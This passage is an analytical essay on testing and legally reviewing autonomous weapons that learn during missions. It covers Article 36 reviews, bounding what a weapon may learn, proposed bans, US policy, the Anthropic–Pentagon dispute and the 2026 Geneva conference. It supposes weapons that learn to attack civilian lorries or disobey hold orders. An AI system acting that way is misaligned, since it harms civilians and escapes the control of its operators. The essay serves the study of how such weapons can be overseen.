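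None of this helps if the weapon learns during a mission and acts on the result before anyone can test it. Haugh and colleagues conclude that testers will need periodic regression tests and also models that predict how learning might change a system's behaviour. Traditional testing assesses a system as it is today, but testers would also have to assess it "as it might become". They call this a new challenge and don't claim to have solved it.

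Learning also multiplies the number of weapons to test. If 1,000 drones learn separately, each becomes slightly different, and testing each one 3,000 times would take three million trials. Testers could save effort by giving 3,000 hold orders in total, each to a drone picked at random from the fleet. If the drones obeyed every order, the fleet's average failure rate would probably be below 0.1%. But the average would also be 0.1% if 999 drones always obeyed and one never did, so a low average does not rule out a drone that always disobeys.

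### What a weapons review involves

A weapon with a low failure rate can still be unlawful. States that belong to Additional Protocol I must judge each new weapon's legality in a *weapons review*, the legal examination that Article 36 requires. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty begins when a state studies a weapon and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. A state that buys a weapon can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another government's review.

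More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but also review weapons, though the United States says it does so as a matter of policy and not because Article 36 binds it. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure, so a government can use a standing committee or a single official. Governments usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the reviews are.

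Reviewers can approve a weapon subject to conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions under which they may use it. If experts can't show that a weapon is predictable, the reviewer might restrict it to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or reject it.

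Buchan worries that if nobody can explain why a weapon tells civilians from combatants so well, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". This seems a little too strong, because three thousand varied trials without a mistake are very unlikely to be luck, even if nobody understands the network. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But a reviewer can't tell from the test record alone what the weapon will do outside the conditions of its tests, and an explanation would help with that.

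Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, so it matters when a changed weapon counts as new. Buchan thinks a material change makes it new, so altering defensive software to pursue attackers into their own networks requires another review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel doesn't. He disagrees with Australia, whose official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including in service. The British Ministry of Defence has said it will review a system again after any change in its use or capability.

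Buchan's test is reasonable when engineers make the changes, because they know what they altered and why. When a weapon alters itself, nobody knows whether the change is material until somebody investigates. In the worked example of the classifier trained on bad labels, the twelfth label moved the parameter w only from 2.35 to 2.45, but that change allowed the weapon to attack civilian lorries. An inspector looking for large changes in the software would have missed it. So a state that adopts Buchan's test for a learning weapon will still have to check the weapon often or limit what it can learn.

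### Reviewing every update

The most widely supported proposal is to repeat the review after deployment, whenever the weapon has learned something that might matter legally. Its supporters can point to the practice of treating a modified weapon as a new one, and it shouldn't matter whether a person or the weapon's own software made the change. The proposal works in principle for a weapon that engineers retrain between missions, because testers can run regression tests on the new version and lawyers can review the results before the weapon is used again.

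The main practical difficulty is reviewing weapons as fast as they change. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains that if American soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects, they invalidate its legal approval, and a central office has to review it again. It argues, based on the war in Ukraine, that a single office can't keep up with how fast soldiers now adapt their weapons. Weapons that adapted themselves would add to the backlog. Reviewers would also need access to weapons near the front, and they might have to examine each one separately if the weapons had learned different things.

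Armed forces could let commanders and their legal advisers do some of the reviews on the spot. Buchan thinks this is legally possible, but doubts that they would understand complicated AI systems well enough, or be able to reach people who do. Automated tests might help, for instance if each weapon reported any change large enough to need a lawyer's attention. But the programmer would have to decide in advance which changes are large enough, and the lorry example suggests this is hard.

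Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before they reach the battlefield. If a weapon learns something at noon during a mission and acts on it at one o'clock, a review the next morning comes too late for anyone it wrongly attacked. Repeated reviews could still satisfy the article if each one covered everything the weapon might learn before the next, but reviewers would need to know the limits of what it might learn.

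### Approving a range of change

Reviewers could instead approve limits on how far the weapon may change. Engineers would build in those limits and would need a new review only to go beyond them.

The classifier for lorries shows how this could work. The weapon may fire only if the lorry's score, 1/(1 + exp(−(w − 1))), reaches 0.8, and wrong labels raise w. Suppose the software stops w from rising above 1. The lorry's score then can't exceed

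1/(1 + exp(0)) = 0.5

however many wrong labels the weapon collects. The reviewer needs to check only one value of w, because the score rises steadily with w and is highest at the limit. Unfortunately, real networks have millions of parameters that affect one another, and keeping each within a narrow range doesn't give a reviewer one worst case to check.

A more practical limit would let learning remove targets from the approved list but never add any. The weapon could carry two classifiers, one frozen and one that learns, and fire only when both classify something as a military target. However the learning classifier changed, the weapon could attack only what the frozen one allows. Reviewers who had approved the frozen classifier's targets would not have to predict what the other might learn. In the lorry example, the frozen classifier's score would stay at 0.27, so the weapon would not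 fire.

Under this arrangement, the weapon couldn't learn to recognise a new type of enemy vehicle without another review. An enemy might also teach the learning classifier to reject real targets, for example by driving tanks around with civilian radio equipment on board. Rejecting real targets would be tolerable in a raid, but not for a gun that has to protect a ship. Any mistakes in F would remain unless the learning classifier happened to remove them.

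Supporters of approving a range often distinguish between optimising a weapon's behaviour and changing it. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target is getting better at what it was already supposed to do, but one that learns to accept targets closer to civilians than the reviewers had approved is doing something new, even if this makes it more likely to destroy the target. The distinction is useful as long as reviewers classify changes by their legal risk. If they looked only at the weapon's stated goal, almost any change would count as optimisation, including the one that exposed the lorries to attack.

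Even when one part of a weapon is limited, what it learns may affect other parts. If a drone learns to save fuel by flying lower, its camera will capture vehicles from an unfamiliar angle, and its frozen classifier may then make more mistakes. Reviewers would have to limit the drone's height as well, or test the classifier at every height the drone might learn to use.

### Forbidding learning in service

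The simplest proposal is to forbid weapons from learning in service. Lundgren and Wood doubt that states could properly test or lawfully use weapons that learn in the field, and consider them "worth pre-emptively banning". The main advantage of a ban is that the weapon in use would be the same one that was tested. Reviewers would also not have to predict what a weapon might learn. The military disadvantage may be fairly small for a drone that flies for an hour, because engineers can collect its recordings and retrain it overnight.

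A ban on learning would be a greater handicap for an unmanned submarine that spends weeks at sea and can't return whenever the enemy changes tactics. A complete ban would also forbid some learning that makes weapons safer. For example, a drone with a damaged wing may crash into a house if it can't learn to compensate.

Lundgren and Wood's legal argument is weaker than it seems, because Article 36 requires a review of whether a weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". If nobody can show that a learning weapon will spare civilians in a town, that is a good reason to forbid its use in towns, but not to forbid a navy from using it against warships in an empty stretch of sea, where a fixed limit on area keeps it away from civilians whatever it learns. A fishing boat may enter the area, as they could reply, but the same problem arises with a weapon that has stopped learning.

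A ban would be difficult to enforce. Engineers can calculate a short digital fingerprint of θ before and after launch, and the two will almost certainly differ if θ has changed. But a government would have to let inspectors see the software, and a loitering munition destroys the evidence when it explodes. The ban would also have to cover an agent's saved notes, not just its parameters.

A narrower rule is probably best. States could forbid any change during a mission, in parameters or memory, that widens the range of things a weapon may attack. They could allow other learning within tested limits and require new tests for each retrained version. This would keep most of the benefits of a ban while still allowing drones to adjust to the wind. Testers would still have to show that the approved version obeys orders, which is difficult.

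### What governments require

American policy requires tests after a weapon changes, but it doesn't forbid learning in service. Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reproduces in its guidebook, any change after the first operational tests must go through appropriate checks to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers have to examine each new or revised "operating state", and some changes may require them to test the whole weapon again. The military service that owns the weapon also has to watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. This provision is important because it covers even a weapon that doesn't learn in service, for example when summer turns to winter.

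The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended attacks, but it leaves officials to decide what that means and how many trials are enough. It also requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data. There are good military reasons for this, but it will mean more versions and less time to test each one. If testers can manage 500 hold orders between updates, tests of the current version alone can't establish an upper limit on the failure rate lower than 0.6%.

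A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which the United States sponsored, deals with learning more directly. It calls on states to make sure, by monitoring or similar means, that "self-learning or continuously updating" systems have not lost critical safety features, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. According to the guidebook, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration by September 2025, including Britain, France, Japan and Australia, but not Russia, China, India or Pakistan.

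In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, China included learning in its definition of autonomous weapons. It listed five features of such weapons. They are lethal, need no human involvement at any point in the mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and show "evolution", which means that they learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expected. The last feature is a real danger, but a weapon apparently needs all five to meet the definition. A drone that learned to attack civilian lorries would fall outside it if the drone could still be switched off. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on such weapons would restrict China very little.

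The definition that government experts agreed on in Geneva in 2026 is much broader. Lundgren and Wood report that it closely follows the American definition but adds that the weapon must be capable of attacks that cause deaths. It doesn't mention learning, so it also covers frozen weapons. Lundgren and Wood think it is too broad, because a system that shoots down missiles can cause deaths when debris falls on a town.

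The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It contrasts autonomous weapons with bullets, which follow a predictable path, but this doesn't settle which weapons are unpredictable enough to ban, since nobody can predict exactly when a Phalanx gun will fire. A workable test would require the weapon's owners to show, with trials of the current version in the conditions of its intended use, that it attacks forbidden targets no more often than some stated limit. A weapon that has stopped learning might pass at sea but fail in a town. A weapon whose choice of targets could change freely during a mission would nearly always fail, because it could stop behaving as it did in the trials.

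### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Pentagon quarrelled openly over reliability with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that even the most capable AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, and that using them would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

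Pentagon officials wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. They said they did not want to use AI for weapons that operated without human involvement, and that the law and department policy, not a private company, should set the limits. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military supply chain, and the company challenged that decision in court.

Amodei's claim was about whether the technology works, while the Pentagon's main reply was about who gets to decide. Amodei had the stronger position on reliability, because anyone who wants to use a system in a weapon should show that it is fit for that purpose. A lack of test results is therefore a reason to wait, though it doesn't prove that the system would fail. His claim was also about general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on a small frozen network that recognises warships.

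The Pentagon's reply would be more convincing if its rules specified how much evidence is enough. Companies also replace their language models every few months, and test results for one model may not hold for the next. An army that built such a model into a weapon would have to repeat its tests for each new model or keep using an old one. The supplier probably knows more about how the model fails, while the army knows more about the mission, so neither could judge the weapon's reliability well alone.

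### The November 2026 review conference

States had a chance to agree on firmer rules at a five-day conference in Geneva in November 2026. It was the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon and that 128 countries have ratified. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of the year. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

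The conference agreed on less, giving a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend what legal force it should have, according to Anews. The instrument could be a binding protocol to the convention or a statement that no state has to follow. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

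The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision that nearly all the others support. Activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language, and advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the week's obstruction, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Both countries are leading developers of such weapons and want more freedom to build them. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to keep talking while these weapons "enable atrocities". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that diplomats are very slow.

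The mandate is an improvement on open-ended discussion because the experts now have to produce a text, though critics are right that two more years of talks guarantee nothing. The experts could use the text to specify what evidence a state needs before it uses a weapon that has changed since its last test. Russia and the United States might accept this more easily than a ban, since they too need to know whether their own weapons will obey orders. Both countries are less likely to accept outside inspection of that evidence.

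States that want a ban could instead negotiate a separate treaty, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They wouldn't need Russian or American consent, and they could ban weapons that learn new targets during a mission. But Russia and the United States joined neither of those treaties, and if they also stayed out of a new one, two of the countries most able to build learning weapons would still be free to decide for themselves how much testing is enough.
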